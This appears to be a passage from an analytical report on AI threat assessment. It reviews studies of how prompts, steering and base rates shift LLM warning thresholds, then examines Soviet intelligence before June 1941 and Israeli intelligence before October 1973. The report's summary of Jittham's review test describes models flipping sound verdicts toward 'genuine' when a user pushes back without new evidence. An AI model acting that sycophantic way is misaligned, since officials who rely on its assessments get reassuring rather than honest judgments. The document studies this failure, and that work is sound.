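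The researchers then steered models by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to their internal activity while they answered. On the tool-calling test described earlier, this raised the share of calls from 24 to 29 per cent for gemma-2-9b and from 37 to 55 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B. They also trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which changed the threshold permanently without a significant change in discernment, though for two of the four the data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that kept discernment close to its original value. The result shows that the threshold can move by itself, but ordinary instructions are not selected in this way and may also change discernment.

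Training on correct answers did raise discernment in all four models, and their accuracy on questions held back from training rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. But on other tests of when to act, discernment rose for some models and fell for others.

Two of the paper's smaller findings matter for the wording of a benign-reading policy. Models responded to whether a tool would help or harm but hardly at all to how much, so they were no more likely to approve a very helpful tool than a slightly helpful one. An instruction to wait for strong evidence depends on the model's ability to grade evidence, which these models did poorly, at least when the only clues were words like "slightly" and "dangerously". The researchers also reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. For four of the 16 models tested this way, apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for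 answering "no". A model asked "Is this an attack?" could fail to warn for the same reason.

### When caution reduces discernment

The clearest counter-example is *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Discernment here meant how well a model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In an exploratory test, a system prompt that called for caution hardly moved the threshold but lowered discernment by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale similar to d′.

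In the worked example, where the assessor missed half of all attacks under the instruction, a loss of that size would reduce its d′ from 1.5 to 1.25 and raise the share of missed attacks to 60 per cent. The operator would notice nothing unusual, because the false-alarm rate would be the same as if the instruction had changed only the threshold.

The main experiment, with 168,000 answers, tested temperature. Cacioli had registered a prediction that temperature would change only the threshold, but it also changed discernment. One of the three models was the version of Mistral-7B that Elbaum and Panter used. For that model, a right answer had a 71 per cent chance of receiving more confidence than a wrong one at a temperature of 1.0, but only a 62 per cent chance at 0.1. The low temperature that made this model's responses calmer in the wargame may therefore also make its confidence a poorer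 guide to whether it is right, even though its answers were more accurate at low temperatures. Cacioli attributes the change in discernment to how temperature spreads out the probabilities.

### Telling a model how common attacks are

An operator could tell the model how often similar crises have ended in attack instead of asking it for benign readings. This seems more honest, since a good assessor should use the base rate anyway. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how models respond to base rates. Six models were given a prompt that put the share of AI-written texts at 20, 50 or 80 per cent, then judged whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. As with most of the instructions above, the information mainly moved the threshold. Discernment changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

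It was hard to predict how far the threshold would move. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20 to 80 per cent should multiply by 16 the odds that a text is AI-written. Models that had only been pretrained made just 6 to 51 per cent of that adjustment, measured in log-odds. After further training to act as assistants, five of the six adjusted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Some of this excess arose because the assistants gave more extreme odds in general. The adjustment also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the human share first, the adjustment by one assistant, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 3.8 to 2.0 times the ideal.

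Such an error could suppress a justified warning. Suppose the evidence would put the chance of attack at 90 per cent if half of all such crises ended in attack. If only one in ten does, the correct estimate is 50 per cent. A model that adjusts twice as far as it should, measured in log-odds, will estimate 10 per cent, and one that adjusts half as far will estimate 75 per cent. An operator who supplies an accurate base rate may therefore steer the model strongly toward benign readings by accident.

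Correctly labelled examples did more for discernment. When Laubrock put 16 of them in the prompt, discernment rose reliably in eight of 11 tests on chat messages and four of six on textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. Training on labelled examples was riskier. After training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, one model judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries better, but in chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human. The features that mark AI writing in news apparently mark human writing in chats. Similarly, a ministry that trained an assessor on one rival's exercises could make it worse at interpreting another's.

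### Models that already believe what they read

An operator should also know what a model's warning threshold is without any instructions. People tend to judge statements honest whether or not they are, which psychologists call truth-bias, and language models often share this tendency. This matters for military warning because a rival hiding an attack will usually offer an innocent explanation, such as an announced autumn exercise.

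Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, cites two earlier measurements of how often language models judge statements truthful. Markowitz and Hancock found in 2024 that early models judged 67 to 99 per cent of statements truthful. Barkett and colleagues later reported averages of 59.3 per cent for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and 71.0 per cent for others. Jittham's own test used 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The three reasoning models called 49.7 per cent of the reviews genuine on average, and the other three called 69.8 per cent genuine.

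Results vary widely around these averages. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, with a fake review counted as an attack and a verdict of "fake" as a warning. A positive c means the model is biased toward judging reviews genuine.

| Model | Reasoning model | Genuine reviews believed | Fakes detected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 74% | 73% | 1.26 | 0.02 |
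| GPT-4.1 | no | 98% | 14% | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 41% | 80% | 0.61 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 73% | 45% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 80% | 44% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | 53% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

GPT-4.1 was right only 56 per cent of the time because it labelled nearly every review genuine, missing 86 per cent of the fakes. Yet its discernment (d′) appears to be the second best of the six models, though this estimate is imprecise because it rests on just two genuine reviews that the model labelled fake. Instructing such a model to favour benign readings would be pointless and might remove its few remaining warnings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled reviews fake too readily, so the instruction could have helped it. Reasoning does not reliably prevent truth-bias, as DeepSeek's reasoning model was more inclined to label reviews genuine than its other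 model. All six models are now old, and newer ones may have quite different thresholds.

Jittham also challenged the models after they had answered. Asking "Are you sure?" increased the share of "genuine" verdicts for every model, by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. When the user claimed that the opposite answer was right, the share rose by an average of about 11 points according to the paper's tables, or 12.8 according to its text. Under that second challenge, o3 detected only 55 per cent of the fakes, and its d′ fell from 1.26 to about 0.90. Some loss was inevitable because the user contradicted right answers as well as wrong ones. Still, an official who doubts an alarming assessment and asks the model to think again could get a more benign reading without supplying new evidence.

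### From these tests to military warning

None of these studies counted missed attacks under an instruction to presume benign intent. The expectation of more misses is an inference based on the assumptions that the instruction will change how often a model warns, that it will leave the model's discernment about the same, and that judging a rival's intentions resembles the experimental tasks.

There is good evidence from refusal tests and code review that instructions change how often a model warns. In the refusal tests, all 13 models moved in the same direction between refuse-first and answer-first prompts. The size of the change is much less certain, as is its direction for some models. An operator could not safely measure the change on a convenient substitute task either, because Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's threshold on their physical questions and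 its threshold on three of four other tests of when to act.

A reasonable first guess is that an instruction to prefer innocent explanations leaves a model's discernment unchanged, but the cautious prompt in the trivia test and the user's pushback in the review test both reduced discernment. Labelled examples improved it, but they gave models information about the task, which a general instruction doesn't do. The worked example assumed that the instruction only raises the threshold for warning, so it may understate the number of missed attacks.

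The comparison with military intent is the weakest part of the inference. The wording of a request usually shows whether it is unsafe, and a flaw in code is there for a reviewer to find. The border exercise contains no such evidence of intent, and the rival's leaders may not have decided what to do. A model is probably less discerning in such a case, so a given change of threshold would increase misses by more. At a d′ of 1, the shift in threshold between the refuse-first and answer-first prompts would raise misses from 42 to 52 per cent, compared with 19 to 26 per cent at the d′ of the refusal tests.

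A military assessor would also probably write a series of reports over days or weeks, reading its earlier ones before each new assessment. The code tests suggest that an earlier finding of "safe" makes another one more likely. A slightly benign reading on Monday could therefore bias Tuesday's the same way, even if the new images were more alarming. No experiment described here tested such a sequence.

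A direct test would present a model with many crises, some ending in attack, and count its hits and false alarms with and without the instruction. By ordinary statistical standards, a researcher would need about 50 attacks for each version of the prompt to detect the worked example's rise in misses from 23 to 50 per cent, and more than 500 to detect a rise from 19 to 26 per cent. There are too few well-documented surprise attacks for that, and models' training data includes how the famous ones ended. Researchers would have to invent most of the cases, and the results would depend on how realistically they wrote the signs of an attack.

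## The Soviet failure to act on warnings of the German invasion in June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union before dawn on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa. Soviet intelligence officers had been reporting German preparations for war since December, but the attack still took the army by surprise. Joseph Stalin's opinions steered these officers toward benign readings much as a written instruction would have, though as far as anyone knows they had no such instruction. Stalin read their reports himself, and in the purges of the late 1930s he had shown what could happen to officials he distrusted.

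According to Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack in the east before settling his war with Britain. He therefore assumed that German troops near the Soviet border were there for some other reason, and that anyone who warned of an attack was either mistaken or trying to provoke a war. This benign reading of Germany depended on his distrust of Britain, which he suspected of spreading rumours to draw him into the fighting.

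### What Soviet intelligence had reported

The first important report reached Moscow on 29 December 1940, 11 days after Hitler signed the plan for Barbarossa. The Soviet military attaché in Berlin wrote that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union, and he confirmed this on 4 January. But the historian Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Lost Chance"), shows that much of the detail was wrong. The attaché's source had not seen the order. The source expected war in March, then in the spring, once Germany had defeated Britain. Hitler's plan was to complete preparations by 15 May and defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. The source was right that Hitler had decided on war, but his main mistake, that Germany would defeat Britain first, supported what Stalin already believed.

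The troop build-up was harder to miss. *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (Gorodetsky, 1989) reproduces German figures showing 34 divisions in the east on 12 March, 59 on 23 April, 100 on 5 June and 124 on the day of the attack. Until early April the Germans could partly explain the build-up by their campaign in the Balkans. Soviet officials kept reporting it after that. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists a 5 June report to Stalin from Lavrenty Beria, the interior commissar, about German, Hungarian and Romanian troops near the border.

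An earlier error may have made these numbers less alarming. Meltyukhov notes that Soviet intelligence estimated Germany had 7,300 tanks at the end of 1938, although it had only 3,474 eight months later, and that later estimates built on the inflated ones. If analysts still thought the German army was much larger than it was, the forces facing the Soviet Union would have seemed a smaller share of it, and less like the main effort.

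German reconnaissance planes also flew deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times in the year before the invasion, according to the introduction to *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), a statement by the Soviet news agency TASS. One plane that had to land was carrying aerial photography equipment. Steury writes that Soviet forces tolerated these flights, and even let German soldiers cross the border in search of intelligence, to show that the Soviet Union had no plans to attack.

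Foreign warnings were easy to dismiss as self-interested. Churchill and Roosevelt both tried to alert Stalin, but Britain badly needed another ally, and Steury thinks Stalin had no particular reason to trust either man. When a Czech agent reported in April that Germany would attack, Stalin blamed an English provocateur, according to Global Village Space, a magazine. Even the German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich von der Schulenburg, gave a warning, which Steury calls bizarre. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with access to the German embassy in Tokyo, later became famous for his warnings, but Meltyukhov finds many errors and contradictions in them. He argues that Sorge, who relied on embassy staff for information, unwittingly passed on German disinformation too.

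Steury cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. Nobody has made a matching count of reports that pointed the other way. Meltyukhov complains that editors have mostly published the reports that later events confirmed, which is the same problem as with Pearl Harbor. Some warnings were false. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *German Denial* (1941) records that on 19 June an American broadcaster said it had heard Turkish radio announce that the invasion had already begun. Each time a predicted date passed without an attack, the next prediction would have seemed less believable, even if the earlier one had been right about Hitler's plans at the time.

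### Golikov's report of 20 March 1941

General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarised the evidence in a report to Stalin on 20 March. The Presidential Library's *March*, a list of archive documents, gives the report's subject as German statements, organisational measures and possible operations against the Soviet Union. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, reproduced the report's main passages in his memoirs.

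Golikov first reported what his sources had heard about German intentions, then described several possible plans of attack. Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?* counts three such plans, one of them correct, and a fourth that it considers fantastic. In the version closest to the real plan, three army groups would advance on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev from about 20 May. The sources had the directions right but the commanders wrong. Golikov also passed on an estimate from Berlin that war would begin between 15 May and 15 June.

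His conclusions contradicted this evidence. He judged that Germany would most probably attack after defeating Britain or making a favourable peace with it. He called reports that war was inevitable that spring disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

The first conclusion made an attack depend on something that had not happened, much as the Israeli analysts' "Concept" did in 1973. The second did more lasting damage because it led readers to dismiss evidence that had not yet arrived. If talk of a spring war was disinformation, more such talk meant only that the campaign was growing. An assessor who reasons this way may never come closer to issuing a warning, even as the evidence improves.

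Meltyukhov defends Golikov, arguing that the reports contradicted one another and that some described talks between Britain and Germany, which seemed to support the idea that Hitler would settle with Britain first. Gorodetsky adds that Golikov tended to hold back evidence that conflicted with Stalin's views, but stressed the importance of this report and of another on 5 May. Golikov may have been protecting himself while still letting Stalin see the evidence. Stalin could have rejected the conclusions, but they were the ones he wanted.

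Murphy argues that Golikov suppressed or altered unwelcome reports out of fear. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941, whereas Golikov prospered. This contrast is a little too simple. Kołakowski (2004) agrees that Proskurov failed to allow for what Stalin wanted to hear, but also blames his dismissal on a quarrel with Marshal Timoshenko, whose intrigues later led to Proskurov's arrest. Golikov could have known of the dismissal when he wrote his report, but not of the execution. Fear also did not silence everyone, since Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the security service, passed on his agents' warnings until the invasion and kept his post throughout the war.

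Golikov kept looking for evidence. On 3 June he asked his officers to recheck the number of German divisions east of the Oder and to report anything they knew of plans against the Soviet Union, according to Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*. By then his attaché in Berlin, General Tupikov, had told him that the Soviet Union was Germany's next enemy and that the two would certainly clash within the year.

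### Waiting for an ultimatum

Even people who took the build-up seriously could interpret it as pressure. Stalin expected Germany to present demands before it attacked, perhaps for grain, oil or territory. Gorodetsky describes the common view among historians that Stalin took the warnings for a "war of nerves" that had to end in an ultimatum. On this reading, Hitler had put divisions on the border to strengthen his position in a future negotiation, and adding more meant only that his demands would be larger.

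The Soviet belief that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking had some basis, since he had made demands on Czechoslovakia and Poland before moving against them. But in April 1941 he attacked Yugoslavia without an ultimatum, which should have weakened the belief just as the evidence on the Soviet border was getting stronger.

Because Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, Germany could also reassure him simply by making no demands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he put the chance of an attack that summer at 30 per cent before considering whether Germany had made any demands, and that if Germany only wanted concessions, there was an 80 per cent chance that it would not have asked for them by mid-June. The absence of an ultimatum should then have lowered his estimate to 21 per cent if he believed that half of all attacks come without one, and to below 3 per cent if he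 believed that only one in 20 does.

In his radio broadcast on the day of the invasion, the foreign minister, Molotov (1941), complained that Germany had attacked "without any claims" on the Soviet Union. He meant this as proof of German treachery, but his government had been waiting for such claims as a sign that Germany was going to attack.

### The German cover stories

The Germans could not hide more than a hundred divisions, so they invented reasons for the build-up, mainly that it was an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Murphy found two letters, apparently from Hitler to Stalin, in published Russian sources. In them Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombers and to conceal his preparations for a landing in the British Isles, and gives his word of honour that he will not attack. Steury concedes that some historians may doubt the letters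 are authentic, but he finds them hard to dismiss.

This story fitted Stalin's belief that Hitler would deal with Britain first. It also explained the secrecy of the movements in advance, since an army preparing to surprise Britain would hide its preparations too. The Balkan campaign provided a second innocent explanation, and in June TASS was still describing the troops in the east as forces that had finished fighting in the Balkans. Rumours of coming German demands strengthened the belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum.

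In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), Barton Whaley argued that the expectation of an ultimatum was decisive because it removed Stalin's doubts and left him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Historians had more often explained surprise attacks by the confusing signals that analysts face. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues quote Whaley's judgement in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980) and distinguish two kinds of deception. One adds confusion by making several possibilities plausible, so that the target delays or spreads its forces thinly. The Allies did this before the Normandy landings by threatening coasts from Norway to the eastern Mediterranean. The other reduces confusion by making one false account convincing, so that the target prepares for the wrong thing.

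A confused threat assessor can report its confusion, and a cautious government may then prepare for several possibilities. But an assessor convinced by a false account will report a low chance of attack, with no sign that anything is wrong. Daniel and colleagues think deception rarely succeeds this completely, because prudent commanders keep plans for other contingencies. They regard Barbarossa as an unusually strong case. US Army doctrine quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *military deception* recommends this kind of deception against strong-minded leaders who accept high risks.

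The second kind of deception also works even when the real plan leaks. Dozens of clues to the plan reached Moscow, but Stalin took them for Allied provocations, so the Germans did not have to discredit each one. As Daniel and colleagues observe, the clues therefore helped the deception.

### Stalin's decisions in June

On 14 June *Pravda* printed the TASS statement, which denied that Germany had made any demands, said both countries were keeping to their pact and dismissed rumours of a German attack as baseless. It said German troops had presumably moved east for "motives having nothing to do with Soviet-German relations". According to Papers Past's *Moscow's Denial*, a longer version broadcast on Moscow radio the day before linked the rumours to British ambassador Sir Stafford Cripps's return to London and blamed them on forces hostile to both countries.

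A public denial is poor evidence of what a government believes. Thurston, the American chargé in Moscow, told Washington that TASS had issued a similar denial in June 1940, rejecting reports that the Soviet Union had massed 100 to 150 divisions on the Lithuanian border with Germany. The 1941 statement may have been an invitation to Berlin to confirm its good intentions or state its demands. But Soviet officers read *Pravda* too, and they learned from the statement which interpretation their government had approved. Gorodetsky notes that it caused confusion in the high command.

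The Germans understood that Moscow wanted peace. Schulenburg had argued this to Berlin on 24 May, in a telegram summarised in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. But on 15 June, a day after *Pravda* printed the statement, the German foreign minister sent word that Hungary should prepare for a break with the Soviet Union. Reassurance can calm a rival that fears attack, but Hitler had decided to invade for other reasons.

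In the memoir published in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin recalls that his agents in Berlin then sent an urgent message, on 16 June, that Hitler had finally decided to attack on 22 June. Stalin summoned Fitin and his superior to a meeting the next day. Fitin was writing after the war and may have remembered the warning as more exact than it was. In the published text of the written report, dated 17 June, the agents say only that preparations are complete and a strike could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene language, that the source in the German air force staff was spreading disinformation.

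The source was genuine. Like the user in Jittham's review test, Stalin put pressure on the assessors without giving them new evidence. His reaction to such a report was also common. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten cases in which one side unexpectedly obtained valuable enemy information. The recipients accepted all five planted finds and rejected four of the five real ones because they seemed too good to be true.

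In the last hours before the attack, the high command alerted the troops but still told them not to respond to provocation. *Execute not pardon* reproduces the orders that the Baltic military district passed on to two of its armies at 2.25 a.m. Units were to be fully ready for a sudden attack and to repel a major offensive, but they were not to fire in response to provocations or at German aircraft that had not begun hostilities. An officer under fire in the dark therefore had to decide whether he was facing a provocation or an invasion, which his government had failed to determine in six months.

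### Whether Stalin was deceived

Whaley credits the surprise mostly to the Germans. Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005), which draws on three collections of Soviet documents that Whaley never saw, blames Stalin, arguing that the intelligence services supplied ample warning and he ignored it. Steury agrees but thinks Murphy is too ready to count every report as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to East Prussia in May 1941, for example, may have had nothing to do with an attack on the Soviet Union.

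Gorodetsky, in a 1989 article and in *Grand Delusion* (1999), presents Stalin as a calculating statesman in a weak position. Stalin's army was not ready, German industry could draw on most of Europe, and he feared that Britain and Germany would make peace and leave him to face Hitler alone. He therefore had good reason to give way and gain time. But Gorodetsky also writes that fear of an Anglo-German peace seriously distorted Stalin's view of events and made him more passive as the attack approached.

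Meltyukhov goes further in excusing the assessments, though not the policy. At least five Soviet agencies collected intelligence, and he thinks they obtained about as much as they could but lacked the analysts to filter out German disinformation. No report made German intentions clear. His book is controversial because he also argues that Stalin was planning his own attack, for which the army would not have been ready before 15 July. Myakota and Kudryashov (2025) reject this argument in *Советские планы ответа на военные приготовления Германии* ("Soviet plans for responding to Germany's military preparations"), concluding that the Soviet war plans of spring 1941 were working drafts that the government never adopted.

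Nobody can measure how much the German deception added. As Daniel and colleagues point out, when a deceiver reinforces what the target already believes, historians cannot tell whether the target would have kept the belief anyway. Stalin's own expectations about Britain and the ultimatum could have misled him without German help. But the cover stories gave him an explanation for troops he could not ignore, and without it he would have found it harder to keep those expectations.

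Stalin's reasoning is much easier to defend for the winter than for June. In January he had a secondhand report with the wrong date. By the middle of June he had six months of reports from separate sources, and Germany had three times as many divisions in the east as in March. The reports contradicted each other on the date and the exact plan, but that was no reason to doubt that an attack was possible. He also distrusted Churchill's warnings because they served British interests, yet he accepted German explanations that served German interests just as obviously.

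### Failing to believe and failing to prepare

Stalin's actions suggest that he took the danger somewhat seriously. Gorodetsky shows that Soviet reinforcements moved toward the border in stages that matched the German build-up, and that the largest movement began around 13 June, just as TASS was denying any threat. He interprets this as a last-minute attempt to prevent an attack without provoking one. Stalin may have thought an attack unlikely but possible. If so, the disaster came partly from how he responded to the risk.

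The Soviet response to the warnings was poor. At the end of April Zhukov had to carry out a plan for defending the frontier that came without operational orders. The army spread its troops along the whole border without enough supplies or defensive equipment, even in salients where the Germans could easily cut them off. It had stripped the old fortified line of its guns before the new one was finished. Soviet doctrine called for carrying the war quickly into enemy territory and barely covered how an invasion would begin. On the first morning, German units broke through and went on to encircle hundreds of thousands of soldiers, while the German air force destroyed Soviet aircraft on the ground.

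Stalin could not have prevented all of this even if he had believed a warning. Accepting the report of 17 June would have given him five days, enough to disperse aircraft and alert the garrisons but not to finish the fortifications or replace the officers he had purged. Accepting the more accurate parts of Golikov's report would have given him three months. The harm done by a benign reading therefore depended heavily on how early it began.

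Stalin held back because he thought mobilisation might start the war he wanted to postpone. This caution would have been sensible if Germany had been acting out of fear, and it was still a real objection to moving armies forward, but it was a much weaker objection to precautions that threatened nobody, such as camouflage. Meltyukhov notes that the western border districts had orders to camouflage their airfields and equipment, but the deadline was 1 July, nine days after the invasion began.

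## The Israeli failure to foresee the attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, one of the holiest days in the Jewish calendar. Israel won the war that followed, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died in 19 days of fighting. Most of its soldiers were reservists, who needed time to reach the front, and the government had begun to call them up only on the morning of the attack.

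Israeli analysts in 1973 worked from a stated theory about the conditions under which Egypt and Syria would go to war, later known as the Concept, whereas Soviet officers in 1941 had to guess which interpretation Stalin wanted. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, held this theory and was solely responsible for warning the government. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, collected information but did not analyze it.

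### The premises of the Concept

According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it could counter the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Aman concluded that neither country would attack until Egypt had long-range aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and Scud missiles that could deter Israel from bombing targets deep inside Egypt.

The Concept was a reasonable theory when Aman adopted it, because it largely matched what Egypt's own generals believed. At the start of the 1967 war, about 200 Israeli planes destroyed more than 400 Egyptian aircraft, and Israel then captured the Sinai peninsula up to the Suez Canal. Egypt later built a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles along its side of the canal. Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the 1973 failure, explains in the Hebrew article *Between Two Failures* (2025) that Egyptian commanders thought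 they could cross the canal under the protection of the missiles, but that any troops who advanced further would be exposed to Israeli aircraft. Mossad's agents in Egypt reported that the high command was unwilling to fight under those conditions.

The Concept stopped being accurate in late October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his senior commanders that negotiations over Sinai were deadlocked and that he wanted to go to war without waiting for more weapons. He had settled on a limited war, in which the army would take some territory in Sinai and the shock would start a political process to recover the rest. Aman was right that Egypt could not win a large war without better aircraft, but the Concept also relied on the unstated and mistaken assumption that Egypt would fight only a large war.

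Israel soon had the information it needed to correct this mistake. Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to Sadat and son-in-law of the previous president, had been spying for Mossad since 1970. He reported Sadat's decision within days, and Mossad obtained the minutes of the meeting. Marwan also supplied the plan for crossing the canal, which Egypt later carried out almost unchanged. Bar-Joseph cites an Aman document from May 1973, based on Marwan's information, which implied that Egypt had no operational plan to advance to the mountain passes further into Sinai. But Aman's head, General Eli Zeira, and the chief of its Egyptian branch, Yona Bandman, refused to accept that Egypt would fight without the aircraft. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, later said that he had passed on Egypt's new strategy, but Zeira denied it.

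The Concept specified what evidence would overturn it, which was an advantage over a general instruction to prefer benign readings. Anyone could check whether the aircraft had arrived. But relying on that evidence also made Aman watch for the wrong thing. According to Copple, Zeira looked for signs that Egyptian airfields were preparing a large bombing campaign, and judged that the air force could not be ready before the winter. Egypt had already decided to begin with a ground assault across the canal instead.

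Aman correctly assumed that Syria would wait for Egypt before attacking. It used this premise mainly to discount Syrian preparations, reasoning that Syria could not be about to attack because Egypt was not. But the same premise supports the opposite inference. If Syria would never attack alone and was visibly getting ready to attack, then Egypt was probably getting ready too. An analyst could have learned this from the Syrian front only if they were still unsure whether Egypt would attack.

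### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan and other Mossad sources warned that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, read some of the raw intelligence themselves and took the danger more seriously than Aman did. The army went on an alert known as Blue-White. May passed without an attack, and the people who had judged war unlikely appeared to have been right.

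Aman's officers had been wrong about Egypt's intentions. According to Bar-Joseph, Egypt and Syria postponed the war because Syria wanted to strengthen its air defences first, and Marwan reported this at the end of April. Yet when no attack came that spring, the officers became more confident in the Concept.

Anyone who didn't know about the postponement would have been rational to become somewhat more confident in the Concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thought the Concept 70 per cent likely to be true. He expected a 2 per cent chance of war in May if it was true, and a 60 per cent chance if Sadat had decided to fight without the aircraft. When no war came, his confidence in the Concept should have risen to 85 per cent. But if he believed Marwan's explanation, it should have fallen sharply, because a postponement implied that Egypt had intended to fight. Marwan's reports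 were consistent, but a sceptic would have found it hard to tell whether he was explaining a real postponement or excusing a wrong prediction.

Blue-White also made a second mobilisation within months hard to contemplate, according to *The Negative and the Print* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) by the retired Greek intelligence officer Konstantinos Nizamis. He writes that the alert had cost Israel millions, embarrassed the government and damaged the credibility of later warnings. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment similarly responded more slowly to an alarm that had often sounded falsely. Israeli ministers had less reason for distrust than the students, since they had experienced only one alert and had been told why no attack followed.

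Zeira later defended his assessment with a story about two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace, and the blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row. Zeira asked which one you would believe. Azar Gat, an Israeli military historian, retells the story in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. The story describes the base rate fairly, but it is a poor argument for listening to the blue parrot. Aman's job was to tell the government which days were different, and neither parrot can do that. Neither changes its prediction when the evidence changes, so both have a discernment of zero.

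Blue-White also did some good. During the alert, the army moved a reserve armoured brigade's equipment to a camp nearer the Golan Heights, the plateau Israel had taken from Syria in 1967. The brigade could therefore reach the front faster in October, and Gat thinks this helped save the Golan. Anyone calculating the cost of false alarms should subtract benefits like this.

### How Egypt hid its preparations

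Since the late 1960s, Egypt had held a series of exercises called Tahrir ("liberation"), which rehearsed an invasion of Sinai and made large troop movements near the canal look normal. Bar-Joseph says that they took place twice a year. Copple says that they were yearly and intended to accustom Israeli analysts to surges of troops. The army had to practise crossing the canal anyway, so the exercises would have had some of this effect even if nobody had planned it. Most of the Egyptian army was also permanently stationed along the canal, so the final reinforcement could begin late.

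About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up four divisions of reservists for that autumn's exercise. At any other time of year this would have been a serious warning sign. On 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Four divisions normally contain far more men than that, so a large number probably stayed with their units, but the announcement made it seem that the exercise was ending. Israel planned to call up its own reserves at least two days before a war. Copple argues that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay that decision and didn't need complete surprise.

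Masking makes an attack look more harmless, while conditioning adds another alarming-looking event to the harmless curve each time a large exercise ends peacefully. If an autumn exercise and an attack both begin with the same number of troops at the canal, the troop count is no longer evidence for either.

Analysts in that position have to look for things that an attack requires and an exercise doesn't, and Israel found several. Unit 848, which intercepted communications, and observers on the canal reported huge ammunition convoys and a higher state of alert in the Egyptian air force. Engineers were clearing minefields and preparing places to launch a crossing. Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. A realistic enough exercise might include any one of these, but it was much harder to explain all of them together as an exercise.

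### The last ten days

Syria had been moving forces toward the Golan since August, and faster in September. After Israel shot down 12 Syrian fighters in an air battle on 13 September, Aman interpreted the build-up as a reaction to the battle rather than part of a plan for war. Bar-Joseph says that Aman thought Syria wanted revenge, whereas Gat says that it thought Syria feared another Israeli attack.

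On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan met Meir. The Jordanians gave Israel details of the Syrian deployment and war plan and said that war was likely but not certain. A few days later the CIA passed on the same information, but it had also come from Jordan, so it added little independent support.

The exercise Tahrir-41 began on 1 October. A good Mossad source warned that it was cover for a real attack and listed ways in which the Egyptian army had departed from its routine. Aman continued to describe the activity as an exercise. Bandman later had to explain to the commission of inquiry why he had given so little weight to the observers on the canal. He said his branch had tested its assessment from Cairo's point of view and not from that of the Firdan bridge, one of the canal crossings. He started from what he thought Sadat wanted and asked whether the local reports fitted. An analyst who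 started from the local reports might have asked why the Egyptians needed so much ammunition.

Albert Sudai, who headed the political section under Bandman, was convinced for a week that war was coming and said so in every meeting he could. Yoel Ben-Porat, the commander of Unit 848, also expected war. Bar-Joseph found that Aman generally let its officers disagree, despite some pressure on them to conform. But Zeira told ministers flatly that war was unlikely and didn't mention the disagreement. If ministers had known Aman was divided, they might have asked for precautions that "low probability" did not seem to justify.

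The strongest evidence arrived in the last two days. On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet advisers' families were hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria. Zeira later said this troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. The next morning he had new aerial photographs, the first successful ones in ten days, which showed a larger Egyptian deployment than any before it. By then too many details were inconsistent with an exercise, so Aman instead attributed the activity to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack. This explanation was also benign, and Aman still rated the chance of war as low.

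That afternoon Unit 848 deciphered a telegram in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets were evacuating because Egypt and Syria had told them they were about to go to war. Zeira held the telegram back from the chief of staff, General David Elazar. Marwan, meanwhile, had asked to meet Zamir urgently in London. He had no radio, so he could deliver a warning only as fast as he could arrange a meeting. His warning that war would start that day reached Israel before dawn on 6 October.

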